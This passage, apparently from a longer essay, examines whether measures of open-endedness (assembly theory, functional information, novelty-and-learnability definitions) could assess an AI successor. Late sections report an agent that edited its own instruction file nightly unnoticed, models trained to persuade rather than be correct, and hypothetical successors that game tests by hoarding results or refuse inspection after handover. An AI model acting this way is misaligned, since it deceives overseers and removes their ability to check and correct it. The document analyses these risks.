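Only material from living things gave estimates above about 15. The bay sediment and some of the whisky scored lower, as the team expected, since organisms also make many simple molecules. An estimate below 15 therefore doesn't rule out life, but the team argues that chemistry without life can't produce a higher one.

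The result is impressive, but it comes from one instrument and a couple of dozen samples, all from a solar system with one known example of life. *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry* (Rutter, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) has since used machine learning to infer the index from spectra. It recommends careful calibration and standard instrument settings before anyone relies on the method in a planetary mission.

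### Minerals above the threshold

Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, looked for lifeless counterexamples among minerals. Heteropolyanions are tightly bonded, negatively charged clusters of metal, oxygen and other atoms, which the researchers think assemble in water before a crystal forms. The researchers calculated assembly indices for the clusters in eleven minerals. The clusters in two of the rarest, ewingite and ilmajokite, had indices of 20 and 21.

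Hazen and colleagues also found that assembly theorists had been calculating the index in two ways. The 2021 algorithm counts the first bond as a step and the later exact method doesn't, so the amino acid tryptophan has an index of 12 by the first method and 11 by the second. They suggest that the threshold for the exact method would be 13 or 14. Both minerals score 18 by that method, so they exceed the threshold either way.

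Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024) replied to this in *Experimental Measurement of Assembly Indices are Required*. According to the abstract, their indices come from measurements of covalently bonded organic molecules, whereas Hazen's come from calculations on charged units that nobody can isolate in solution. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, add that real crystals have defects, so the idealised repeating units don't exist in identical copies.

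The reply is fair about the experiment, since no one has measured an ewingite cluster by mass spectrometry and found a value above 15. But it narrows the original claim. In 2021 Marshall and colleagues said that the method could reveal living systems "irrespective of their elemental composition", as long as they were made of molecules. If the threshold holds only for organic molecules, treating a high index in anything else as a sign of life needs a separate argument. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) treats minerals as an open area, where researchers still have to work out at what scale to count copies.

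The number 15 doesn't carry over to other kinds of object. Almost any English sentence of thirty letters has an index above 15 if letters are the basic parts.

### Discovery, production and open-ended evolution

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Sharma and colleagues made assembly theory a general account of selection and connected it to open-ended evolution. They compare how long a system takes to discover a new kind of object with how long it takes to produce another copy of one it already has.

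If discovery is much faster than production, the system uses up its material on a huge variety of objects before any of them becomes common. Their example is the formose reaction, which ends in a tar of many different molecules, each too rare to identify. If production is much faster, the system fills up with copies of simple objects. Complicated objects can both appear and become common only when discovery and production take similar amounts of time, and that is where they expect open-ended evolution.

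They also need selectivity. Let N_a be the number of objects with index a. New objects at the next level appear at a rate proportional to N_a^α, where α is 1 if the system uses everything it has made and less than 1 if it uses only some of it. If N_a is 10,000, then N_a^α is 10,000 when α = 1 and 100 when α = 0.5. A selective system discovers fewer new kinds of object than an unselective one, but it can reach complicated ones before it has used up its resources on every simple one. This differs from measures that treat more novelty as more open-endedness.

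To illustrate this, they simulated chains that grow by joining. In the undirected version, two randomly chosen chains join at each step. In the directed version, the newest chain joins a randomly chosen one. Over 25 runs of up to 10,000 steps each, the directed version reached higher indices and explored a smaller share of the possible chains. They acknowledge that they put the selection in by hand, and by "selection" they mean a persistent bias in what gets built. Their rule of using the newest chain doesn't favour chains that do anything better, and they say they do not model the differences in function on which selection might act.

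Jaeger's independent philosophical review, *Assembly Theory* (2024), concludes that the theory has merit but is less novel than its proponents say, and that it offers no new explanation of biological evolution. This last criticism seems right about the simulation, which shows what a bias does but not how one arises. It isn't an objection to using the formula to detect biases.

### Fifty years of the Game of Life

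*AssemblyCA* (Patarroyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) turns assembly theory into a benchmark for open-endedness. Its artifacts are patterns in Conway's Game of Life, which may sit still, oscillate or travel. A pattern's copy number depends on how many explorers have found it and added it to their libraries. Its complexity is the least work needed to build all of its successive states together, which the paper approximates by repeatedly cutting the grid into quarters and looking for pieces that recur.

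They compared three ways of exploring this world:

| Explorer | What it found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting grids, left to run until they settled | Simple patterns in very many copies, a few complex ones in very few | Undirected |
| Hobbyists, through 50 years of finds in the LifeWiki database | Complex patterns in large numbers | Open-ended |
| Programmed agents that pick a known pattern, modify it and keep any new result | More kinds of pattern than random search at a given complexity, then stagnation at a fairly low level | Not open-ended |

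The comparison distinguishes cases that a measure of novelty alone would not. The agents kept a growing library and built on it, and a count of new patterns would have ranked them above random search. The hobbyists are a human culture, with shared tools, names for things and prestige for discoveries, so this is one of the few attempts to measure open-endedness in something like a civilisation.

But these conclusions depend on the shape of a collection at one moment, which doesn't show whether the community is still discovering things. Part of the difference may also come from selection, since LifeWiki contains patterns that enthusiasts thought worth recording, whereas the random search logged whatever it found. Patarroyo and colleagues say they still need a robust definition of an object in the Game of Life and want to study the hobbyists' culture in more detail.

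Extensions of assembly theory to technology and culture are mostly proposals. Sharma and colleagues expect the theory to apply to computer programs, languages and memes. They point out that many modern devices share a history because they contain transistors, and suggest extending the formula to count such common parts only once. *The Free-Market Algorithm* (2026) borrows the idea that each newly assembled thing becomes a possible part of the next, so the space of possibilities keeps growing. Sharma and colleagues admit that in each new field somebody has to choose parts and joins that correspond to something physical.

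Even with a good choice, cultural works would get strange scores. A city that commissioned a different symphony for every wedding and never performed one twice would have a musical assembly of zero if each symphony counted as an object, because every copy number would be 1. A fugue that develops one short theme for ten minutes would have a lower assembly index than a rambling piece of the same length, because it reuses more of its material.

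### Whether the index is a kind of compression

Hector Zenil of King's College London and several colleagues have argued that the assembly index repackages an existing idea from computer science. Compression programs such as those behind zip files shorten a text by storing a repeated passage once and pointing back to it, which looks very similar to building ABRA once and using it twice. In *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity* (2024), Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco, Zenil and colleagues place the index in the Lempel–Ziv family of compression methods, which work in this way. They argue that the index approximates Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints an object, and does not explain selection.

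Ozelim and colleagues (2024) say in *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy* that a standard compression program, and even simple statistics based on how often each symbol occurs, match or beat the assembly index on the tasks it was supposed to pioneer. They also ask why selection should work only by joining things.

Kempes and colleagues, who include several of the theory's developers, answered with counterexamples. The strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc contain the same letters in the same numbers, so any measure based on letter frequencies gives them the same value, but their assembly indices are 4 and 5 because the first can reuse zb. Lempel–Ziv–Welch, a popular compression method, needs about 45 steps to encode 1,024 identical letters, for which the assembly index is 10. When Kempes and colleagues randomly rearranged a string of six a's, six b's and four c's, the correlation between the two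 measures was only 0.25. They argue that the stronger correlations their critics report come mainly from size, since nearly every measure of complexity rises with length.

Their more general argument concerns computing time. All the methods they discuss run quickly, even on long inputs. Computing the assembly index of a string is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method. Unless all those problems turn out to have fast methods, the index can't be identical to any fast compression method.

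This shows that the assembly index is not identical to the compression programs on the critics' list, but it could still be a form of compression. Kempes and colleagues concede that it might be equivalent to some form of optimal compression. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (April 2026) proved this for strings by showing that the index equals the length of the shortest straight-line program, a list of instructions that each join two earlier items. The seven-row table for ABRACADABRA is such a program. Computer scientists had long studied the same problem as the search for the smallest grammar that generates a text, and in *Assembly Spaces* (2026), Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues, including Walker, use grammar algorithms to put bounds on the index. For strings, then, Zenil's group was right that the index is a form of compression, and Kempes and colleagues were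 right that it differs from each program on the critics' list.

Proponents say this doesn't matter because they never meant to measure compression. The Cronin Group's *Molecular Assembly Q&A* says the index counts the steps needed to construct an object from given operations. Kempes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a polymer whose units spell out the first hundred digits of the number e. A short program can calculate those digits, so the polymer's Kolmogorov complexity is low. But a lifeless pond has no computer to run the program, so the polymer is about as hard to make there as a random one of the same length. The assembly index reflects this difficulty.

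This argument is strong for the origin of life but much weaker for an AI successor, which would have computers everywhere. The successor could produce the digits of e in a moment, and the assembly index would greatly overstate how hard they were to make.

Kempes and colleagues also stress that laboratories can measure a molecule's assembly index with three different techniques, whereas the result of a compression program depends on how the molecule is written as text. This is an advantage in chemistry, but a smaller one if the goal is only to sort samples, because Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues (2024), in *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory*, report that other compression measures also correlate with mass-spectrometry data. The advantage disappears outside chemistry, since no instrument breaks a legal code or a piece of software into its natural parts.

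### A random string copied twice

If the index measures how poorly an object compresses, random objects should have the highest indices. Sharma and colleagues recognize this problem and contrast a DNA molecule, which carries genetic information, with a random string of letters, which takes a lot of information to describe but which nobody considers useful. Their solution is to use copy number, because evolution makes many copies of complicated, functional things. The following example tests that solution with a calculation made for this report.

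Draw 100 letters at random from the alphabet. Adding them one at a time takes 99 joins. By chance, about seven adjacent pairs of letters will repeat earlier ones, which saves about seven joins, so the index is roughly 92. Now photocopy the string once. The collection has two objects of the same kind, and its assembly is

> A = e⁹² × (2 − 1)/2 ≈ 5 × 10³⁹.

Under the assembly formula, two copies of a random hundred-letter string would score higher than any number of copies of a hundred letters from a good poem. English repeats pairs such as TH and HE far more often than random text does, so the poem's assembly index is several steps lower. Going beyond two copies of the poem can at most double its score, which doesn't make up for the lower index.

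Proponents would probably reply that the formula has worked correctly. There are about 3 × 10¹⁴¹ strings of 100 letters, so two identical ones can't be an accident. Something copied the first, and reliable copying needs machinery that is itself a product of selection. Sharma and colleagues make this point about enzymes, which can produce large numbers of unlikely molecules only because selection has preserved the enzymes too. The photocopier likewise depends on a long history of engineering, which in turn depends on a long history of evolution.

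The reply succeeds as a claim about detection, because an astronaut who found the two sheets on Mars should conclude that something living, or something made by living things, had been there.

But the size of the score doesn't measure the selection that went into the photocopier. If the same machine copies a sheet with 100 A's, the string has an index of 8, and the original and its copy together score about 1,500. The random string scores more than 10³⁶ times higher, although the machine and its history are the same and the only difference is that somebody randomised the letters. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) makes a related point, that high assembly with many copies can indicate that selection and memory were involved without identifying which structures stored or copied the information.

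Biochemists can produce this case in the lab. They routinely make DNA strands with random sequences, and thirty rounds of doubling in a standard copying machine turn one strand into about a billion. Copy number then no longer distinguishes the functional molecule from the random one. One might repair this by counting only strings that the machine copies more often than others, but that would require a comparison with copying at random, like the neutral shadow in the activity statistics, and therefore a record of what the machine did.

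### Asking what the object does

Functional information, which scores a level of performance by how few configurations reach it, deals directly with copied noise. The geologist Robert Hazen, whose team found the complex minerals, and his colleagues developed the idea by building on earlier work by the biologist Jack Szostak. According to *Complexity*, Carnegie Science's page on Hazen's research, the core idea is that complexity has meaning only in the context of function.

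Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, illustrate it with a ten-letter message to the fire brigade about a house on the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. Messages such as FIREONMAIN would get a quick response to roughly the right place, and so might some misspelt ones. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible messages would work. The functional information is then

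> I = −log₂(1,000 / 26¹⁰) ≈ 37 bits

(they give 36). The figure falls if the fire brigade only has to have some chance of responding, because more messages qualify. If 100,000 messages met that lower standard, it would be about 30 bits. If only one exact message would do, it would be 47 bits, the most that ten letters can carry.

The assembly index scores the same messages very differently from functional information. FIREONMAIN has no repeated pairs, so its index is 9, the same as that of ten letters of gibberish without repeats. MAPLENMAIN, which would also bring the fire engine, has an index of 8 because it can reuse MA. Both useful messages have at least 37 bits of functional information, while the gibberish has none, even if it is photocopied.

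This advantage comes entirely from having named the function. If the function is instead to open a bank vault whose password is the gibberish, the gibberish has the full 47 bits and FIREONMAIN has zero. Any string gets the maximum score for some function, including our 100 random letters, which would have 470 bits as a password. Functional information is undefined for a function that no possible configuration of the chosen system can perform.

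Even after someone chooses a function, functional information is hard to calculate because it requires knowing how well every possible configuration, or at least a fair sample of them, performs that function. Hazen et al. (2007) could do this for Avida, a world of self-copying programs, by generating ten million random programs at a time and testing what they computed. For RNA, they could measure how well any one sequence binds its target, but not every sequence in a population of 10¹⁴. Wong and colleagues say the calculation is not currently feasible for most complex evolving systems.

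Kempes and colleagues give these difficulties as a reason for leaving function out. Nobody can list in advance everything an object might be used for, but the ways of building it from given parts are finite. They compare the assembly index to temperature, which became useful once physicists had a fixed scale that didn't depend on the vessel or the material. They also argue that copy number can reveal function without anyone having to specify it. For instance, researchers can identify working "jumping genes", stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in a genome, by their many copies.

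In this example, "function" can mean as little as being good at jumping. A jumping gene's copies are evidence of that ability whether or not they help the animal that carries them. Copies of photocopied noise aren't evidence of any ability in the noise, because the machine would have copied anything.

Functional information can also rise without life or purpose. The law of increase proposed by Wong and colleagues covers stars and minerals as well as organisms. A planet's minerals become more varied as new temperatures, pressures and chemical mixtures arise, and the stable ones persist. Wong and colleagues count stability as a function, including a sand dune's resistance to disturbance. They also identify selection for systems that can keep inventing new functions, and suggest that art, music and technology may partly reflect it. This comes closer to the successor criterion than the assembly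 index's count of joins. But a new way to resist erosion, a new instrument and a new nerve agent would each be a new function, and the formula would score each by how rare it is among the alternatives.

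## Whether the measures could be applied to a real successor

Researchers have tried these measures mostly on finished records and small simulations. A successor would still be running when people had to judge it, and it might soon produce things they could not follow. These problems would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition and had full access to the successor's output.

### Infinite claims and finite records

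No finite record of a successor can show that it will always produce new things, and physics seems to limit how long it could. A closed system with finitely many states and a fixed, deterministic rule must return to an earlier state within its Poincaré recurrence time and repeat itself from then on, so it cannot produce new things forever.

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) turned this limit into a definition of open-endedness for finite systems. It divides a system into an "organism" and its environment. The organism shows unbounded evolution if its states, or the rules that govern them, run without repeating for longer than the recurrence time of an equivalent isolated system. It shows innovation if no isolated system with a fixed rule could have produced its sequence of states. An organism that shows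 both is open-ended.

The researchers tested the definition on rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. One of 256 possible rules sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. A row of seven cells has 2⁷ = 128 possible states, so under a fixed rule it must repeat within 128 steps. The researchers let the organism's rule change over time in three ways and counted how many sampled runs were open-ended.

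| Cells in the organism | Rule depends on organism and environment | Rule depends on environment alone | Rule changes at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02% | 42.47% | 7.42% |
| 5 | 3.41% | 10.43% | 2.76% |
| 7 | 1.06% | 0.7% | 0.00047% |

Only the organisms whose rule depended partly on their own state continued to qualify as open-ended as their size increased. Giving them a larger environment also helped. When the environment was two and a half times as wide as the organism, 5.34 per cent of the seven-cell runs were open-ended.

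This definition suits a row of seven cells, but a row of 100 cells has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states. At a billion steps a second, its recurrence time would be about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Adams and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest, as a proxy, counting how often the organism changes its rule and dividing by the number of possible states. In their small rows, this figure rose almost in line with the recurrence time. But a 100-cell organism that changed its rule at every step for a trillion steps would score about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹. One could still compare two systems of the same size, but the comparison would only show which changed its rule more often.

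Random noise can make a system count as open-ended. In *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata*, Adams (2021) let two rows of three cells alter each other's rules. No run was open-ended when each row's rule always depended on the other row, or always on both. When the dependence switched at random from step to step, open-ended runs appeared under every mapping from states to rules that the experiment used. Adams suggests that random events in many parts of a living system may drive its complexity. The result also suggests that the test is easy to pass. A row of seven lights showing the last seven tosses of a coin would be open-ended, because it would eventually show the same pattern twice and follow it with two different ones, which no fixed rule allows.

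Applying the definition to a civilisation would also require its "equivalent isolated system", and nobody knows what that would be.

A simpler answer to the problem of finite evidence is to claim open-endedness only up to a time horizon, but this risks missing a later plateau. The novelty of DeepMind's agent AdA began to level off after about a month of training, so an examiner who stopped after three weeks would have seen no sign of it. Hughes and colleagues could still predict, beyond the data, that AdA would almost certainly not remain open-ended with ten times more computing, because they knew that its tasks and neural network were too limited. Knowing a system's limits can therefore be better evidence than a longer record. For a successor, one would ask what it could run out of, such as energy, memory or problems it can pose. We understand those limits much less well for a civilisation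 than for an agent in a simulated playground.

### The undecidability argument

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, argue that no general test can detect strong open-endedness. Weak open-endedness requires only that a system's complexity always eventually exceeds its current level. A program that prints every possible string in order meets this requirement, though it is hardly creative. Strong open-endedness also requires that complexity never drops by much.

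The complexity measures give random strings a low score. One of them, sophistication, splits a short description of an object into a program that captures the object's pattern and leftover data that has no pattern, and counts only the length of the program. In the model, a system keeps adapting to an environment, and it is adapted at a given moment if a short program can compute the environment from the system's state.

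Their main theorem is that if the adapted states show strong open-endedness, no algorithm can compute when they occur, and at best an algorithm can identify a finite number of them. Suppose that a program could list the adapted states in order. The program and the number *i* would then be enough to describe the *i*-th state. The program has a fixed length, and for infinitely many values of *i* the number has no pattern, so almost all the structure in the state must come from the program. Complexity would keep dropping back to about the same level, which strong open-endedness rules out.

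The theorem rules out a general procedure for testing a system's whole infinite future, but people can still examine the states the system has already produced. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues compare this to an organism's survival. We may not know whether it will keep adapting, but we can tell that it has failed once it is extinct. They also assume infinitely many possible states, whereas a real successor would have finitely many.

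A further argument, which is not in the paper, suggests that the strong version is too demanding. If a computer could simulate both the system and its environment, an algorithm could eventually find every adapted state by trying every short program on every state, with longer and longer time limits. But by the theorem, no algorithm can find more than a finite number of adapted states if they show strong open-endedness. A successor made of ordinary computers in a world that a computer could simulate would therefore fail the strong test, however inventive it was. The one example in the paper fits this conclusion, since it approximates the "busy beaver" function, which grows too fast for any computer to calculate.

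### Who would do the observing

The definition based on novelty and learnability cannot be applied until someone chooses an observer. Hughes and colleagues give priority to humans because they want systems whose products are valuable to people. But humans can follow a system only so far. Once a successor's earlier work no longer helped people predict its later work, it would stop being learnable to them and fail the test, at about the time it surpassed us. It would then get the same result as a television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, although people would judge the two very differently.

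Hughes and colleagues take this as a reason to build systems that people can keep up with. They argue that humans can't guide what they don't understand, and suggest designing open-ended systems to explain themselves, or even giving them the goal of teaching. This is good advice for building a tool, but as a criterion for successors it would reward teaching as well as invention. A successor that didn't explain its work to humans would fail, even if it were as inventive as one that passed. Perhaps a good successor would explain itself, but that is a separate requirement that would need its own defence.

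#### AI judges

AI models could judge more things than any person could. OMNI, a method that Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, uses a language model as a stand-in for human judgements of what is interesting. To help train an agent that could practise a huge number of tasks, OMNI estimates how quickly the agent is improving at each one and asks the language model which would be interesting given what the agent can already do. In a game similar to Minecraft, the researchers added dull variations to the list of tasks, such as collecting a different number of the same item. Agents trained with OMNI did better than agents that practised tasks at random or chose them by learning progress alone. This shows that the language model could recognise boring tasks when the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring.

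ASAL, which researchers at Sakana AI and several other institutions released in December 2024, applies a similar idea to artificial life. It uses a model trained on captioned images, which represents pictures as points in a mathematical space, with similar pictures close together. To look for open-endedness, ASAL takes snapshots of a simulated world, measures how far each one lies from the most similar earlier snapshot, and searches for worlds in which that distance stays large. Among simple grid worlds, it found rules that keep producing new patterns, as Conway's Game of Life does. Random static should score low, since the model would place its frames close together. A long series of new theorems on similar-looking pages would also score low, because ASAL compares only how the snapshots look.

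In 2025 Shubhra Mishra and colleagues compared language models' ratings of mathematical problems with those of online volunteers and of competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many of the models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting, but most did not reproduce the spread of human opinion, and their reasons matched people's reasons only weakly. Later models may do better. Sheth and colleagues warn that a model of interestingness may depart from human values, so that a system guided by it produces work that is new but uninformative or misleading.

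The main problem would remain even with better models. We trust an AI judge because its judgments match ours on cases we can assess ourselves, and a successor's later work would lie outside those cases. A fixed judge would apply a standard of what is interesting that predates the successor. If the judge instead kept learning from the successor's output, we would need a way to tell whether its judgments had improved or had only adapted to that output.

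#### An ideal predictor

Hughes and colleagues also consider an idealised observer based on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. They suggest that all observers who approximate it would eventually agree about which systems are open-ended. That would answer the objection that open-endedness depends only on the observer.

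No computer can carry out the recipe exactly, and "eventually" may be a very long time. The ideal observer is also hard to keep surprising. Suppose a successor ran deterministically in a sealed computer, and a program of K bits could reproduce everything it ever did. It is a standard result that the observer's total surprise over the successor's whole future would be at most about K bits. If K were 10¹⁸ (125 petabytes), the successor could surprise the observer a great deal at first, but the average surprise per artifact would shrink towards zero. A successor that took in information from outside could keep surprising the observer, but only as much as the outside world did.

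#### The successor as its own observer

The definition allows a system to observe itself. Hughes and colleagues give the examples of people's "Eureka" moments and of AlphaGo, which trained against its own policy and learned from the surprises its search turned up. A successor would be best placed to follow its own work, and with a larger memory than ours, it might correctly judge itself open-ended long after we could no longer follow it.

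However, the observer must fix the loss without knowing the system, and a successor acting as its own observer would already know itself and could change its own memory and interests. Outsiders would also have to trust its report of the result, but they would most need a test when they did not yet trust it.

### Proofs that people cannot yet read

A version of the observer problem has already come up in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 377 results, one of which settled the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists were beginning to understand the proof within two weeks. They had expected any proof to need new concepts, but this one worked by finding hidden connections between old ones.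 Some of its techniques came from the mathematicians now studying it.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than an ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

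A measure's score for the Riemann proof depends on whether the artifact is the result or the text. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and someone who was 95 per cent sure of it would gain only about 0.07 bits of information from learning that it is true. The text would contain 17 million bits even at one unpredictable bit per line, but that figure would mean little because Alpöge made the proof long on purpose. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alpöge's admission that the length was a joke and that most of the proof was probably unnecessary. Neither number measures how much the proof adds to mathematics.

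Mathematicians had raised the underlying issue two months earlier, in September, when 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on his blog. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the goal of conceptual understanding. In the past the proxy worked well, because anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss the solution and simplify it until it could go in a student's textbook. When AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, they can get the solution without the rest of this process. The signatories fear that large numbers of "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

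The declaration is about measurement validity. Counting solved problems was a fairly valid measure of understanding while humans did the solving, but became less valid when the method of solving changed. A successor would change far more than that, so a measure that had tracked value throughout human history could stop tracking it after the handover.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, criticizes the declaration in one of the replies that the site Proofs and Prompts published as *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that understanding is what matters but points out that mathematicians are selective about what they understand. They routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. On this view, a checked proof that nobody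 understands is still a tool. If so, a successor could enlarge what humans can achieve without being learnable to them, and the learnability condition would be too strict for judging successors.

M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent, also agrees about understanding. But he says universities spent decades counting papers and citations, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing what institutions rewarded. His point supports the medallists' diagnosis but places some of the blame on institutions. It also means that human civilisation, the natural comparison for any successor, has been judging itself by a similar proxy.

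The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than the declaration. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they hold that a proof has to be something people can share and that gives them understanding, so the AI's work does not count as one. The hypothesis is settled whichever way we define "proof". But their definition draws attention to the work that remains, which Tao calls "proof digestion". According to McBurnett, Tao thinks the most valuable part of that work is the stage when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

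This work complicates the learnability test. The same proof may be opaque to every human in November and clear to graduate students a few years later, so the test's result depends on when it is run and how much effort readers have made by then. A team that spent 13 days on each of OpenAI's 377 results would need more than 13 years. Many teams can work at once, and most of the results presumably need less attention than the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but a successor could announce that many results every day.

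Some of the value in mathematics also leaves no artifact to measure. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and found that the process ends in a constant. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, for example, the third differences are 6 and 6. The same happens with higher powers. He failed to prove the theorem and his discovery was centuries old, so an observer who knew mathematics would have found nothing new in it, but it was worth a good deal to him.

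### Novelty of a kind nobody expected

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue, in a paper on "the open-endedness of detecting open-endedness", that trying to quantify it misses the point. Any measure rests on a model of how the system behaves, and an open-ended system will eventually move outside that model and so outside the measure. They demonstrated this with eight long runs of Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which strings of symbols act on and copy one another. The runs were meant to test whether spatial structure protects the strings against parasites. It did, but the strings also evolved unexpected defences. General measures were only a starting point, and the researchers had to devise new ones for the particular innovations they found.

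Hughes and colleagues reject this conclusion. They hold that once we fix an observer, open-endedness becomes measurable, and people can prove theorems and run experiments about it. A detector based on prediction also has an advantage over the activity statistics, because it can register large prediction errors without a list of components drawn up in advance. But it can't distinguish a great invention from a malfunction or random noise. Somebody has to find the cause and then devise a measure for the new kind of thing, as Stepney and Hickinbotham did.

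Inventing new concepts to describe a simulated chemistry is ordinary scientific work, but a successor's examiners would have to keep inventing them about as fast as the successor did. If humans could do that, the successor would not have left them behind. Sheth and colleagues propose AI overseers that evolve alongside the system they watch and may be open-ended themselves. Such overseers might be able to keep up with the successor, but people could not fully check their judgement either.

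### Deciding early

People would have to decide whether to accept a successor before seeing what it would create in the long run. Suppose a successor has been inventive for ten years, and we are equally likely to be observing it at any point in its inventive period. The chance that the period will last at least a thousand years in total is then one in a hundred. We would be examining a new successor early on purpose, so the chance could be higher, but we couldn't tell how much higher from a ten-year record.

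The same gap exists for safety. Sheth and colleagues define the risk of a future artifact as the harm an observer expects from it, given what they know now. One artifact may pose an acceptable risk while a later one does not, so approving the first does not show that the second is safe. As a small example of this kind of drift, they describe an agent running on the OpenClaw software that reportedly set up a nightly job to add new instructions to the file that governs its behaviour, which people noticed only two weeks later.

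Humans could hand over power in stages and keep the ability to take it back, which would give much better evidence than a single examination. Sheth and colleagues suggest measures that would suit this approach, such as restricting a system's actions in the real world and limiting how much each artifact may differ from the last, so that human oversight can keep pace. But a limit on novelty suppresses the quantity that the successor criterion is meant to measure. Examiners would learn how inventive the successor was under these restrictions, and they would still have to guess what it would do without them.

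### Training for the test

A test used to choose an AI successor would itself influence the candidates, even if none of them tried to cheat. Suppose developers build a thousand candidates and choose the one with the highest score. Each score is the candidate's real quality plus an independent error, and quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of the winner's lead in score over a typical candidate would be error. A less accurate test would make this share larger.

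Training towards the score makes things worse, because it rewards any way of raising the score. Sheth and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human approval made language models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. A candidate could exploit the measures of open-endedness in a similar way, raising its assembly by copying random strings or its evolutionary activity by keeping old components whether or not they were any good.

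A system could tailor its output to the observer to meet the definition based on novelty and learnability, even though the definition prevents the observer from fitting the loss to the system. For example, a successor that had invented nothing for years but had 10,000 unpublished results in store could release one a month, each a little harder than the last and building on earlier ones. Its output would look both novel and learnable to human observers for 833 years. A successor that was still inventing and published everything as soon as it was ready could fail to meet the definition because nobody could keep up.

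Examiners could catch a successor that hoards results by checking when it made each one. They would need access to its memory and internal workings as well as its output. They could insist on this access before the handover, but afterwards the successor could refuse.

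## From interesting to valuable

Suppose someone overcame all these difficulties and showed that a successor was open-ended for a suitable observer. That would still be a finding about prediction, whereas the successor criterion is about value. The most natural way to connect the two goes through interest:

1. The successor is open-ended for an observer.
2. Whatever is open-ended for an observer is interesting to that observer.
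3. Whatever is interesting to an observer is valuable to that observer.
4. Whatever is valuable to that observer is valuable, full stop.
5. So an open-ended successor keeps producing value.

The measures bear only on step 1. The conclusion also needs steps 2 to 4, which are claims about interest and value.

### Whether open-ended systems are interesting

Hughes and colleagues connect their definition with interest in two ways. In the main text, the choice of loss represents what the observer finds interesting. In an appendix, they interpret interest as learnability, so the most interesting parts of a paper are those that teach the reader most.

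If the loss defines what is interesting, the observer has made that choice before the measurement starts. Suppose a botanist cares about the shapes of leaves and chooses a loss that counts only errors about them. If a forest is open-ended under this loss, it will keep presenting leaf shapes that are surprising and instructive. This is worth knowing, since the supply could have run out. But the forest might also be open-ended under a loss that counts only errors about the number of leaves on each tree, and the botanist could find leaf counts tedious throughout. The measure shows how long the supply lasts, but the observer still has to judge whether it is interesting.

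People can care about a prediction without finding its subject interesting. A loss measures how much mistakes matter, and they can matter a lot even when the subject is dull. Share prices, for example, behave roughly like a random walk, which satisfies both novelty and learnability. An investor may care intensely about next year's price and still find a list of closing prices dull.

The observer has to fix the loss in advance, so the loss also can't change when the observer's interests do. A chess beginner looks at captures, and only later learns what pawn structure is and comes to care about it. A loss fixed on the first day would keep scoring the player's games by captures. This matters for successors because Weinbaum's version of the criterion requires new goals.

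If being interesting means being learnable, some boring things count as interesting. Someone who read a country's tax code in order of difficulty would learn steadily, since each chapter helps with the next, and would occasionally meet a chapter harder than any before it, but most people would be bored throughout. Other things interest people without teaching them much. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed that an artifact can be impressive because it is hard to produce and so signals effort, as a cathedral made of matchsticks does.

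Hughes and colleagues don't rely on step 2 themselves. They warn that in a field as broad as mathematics or biology, an open-ended system may end up producing "obscure theorems, useless proteins", and they want ways to steer it towards interesting and useful artifacts. Such steering would be unnecessary if open-endedness guaranteed interest.

The best defence of step 2 is that it describes a tendency. Curiosity may have evolved to draw animals towards things they can learn from. If so, novelty and learnability together would usually produce interest. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has built curious machines since 1990, has the most developed theory of this kind.

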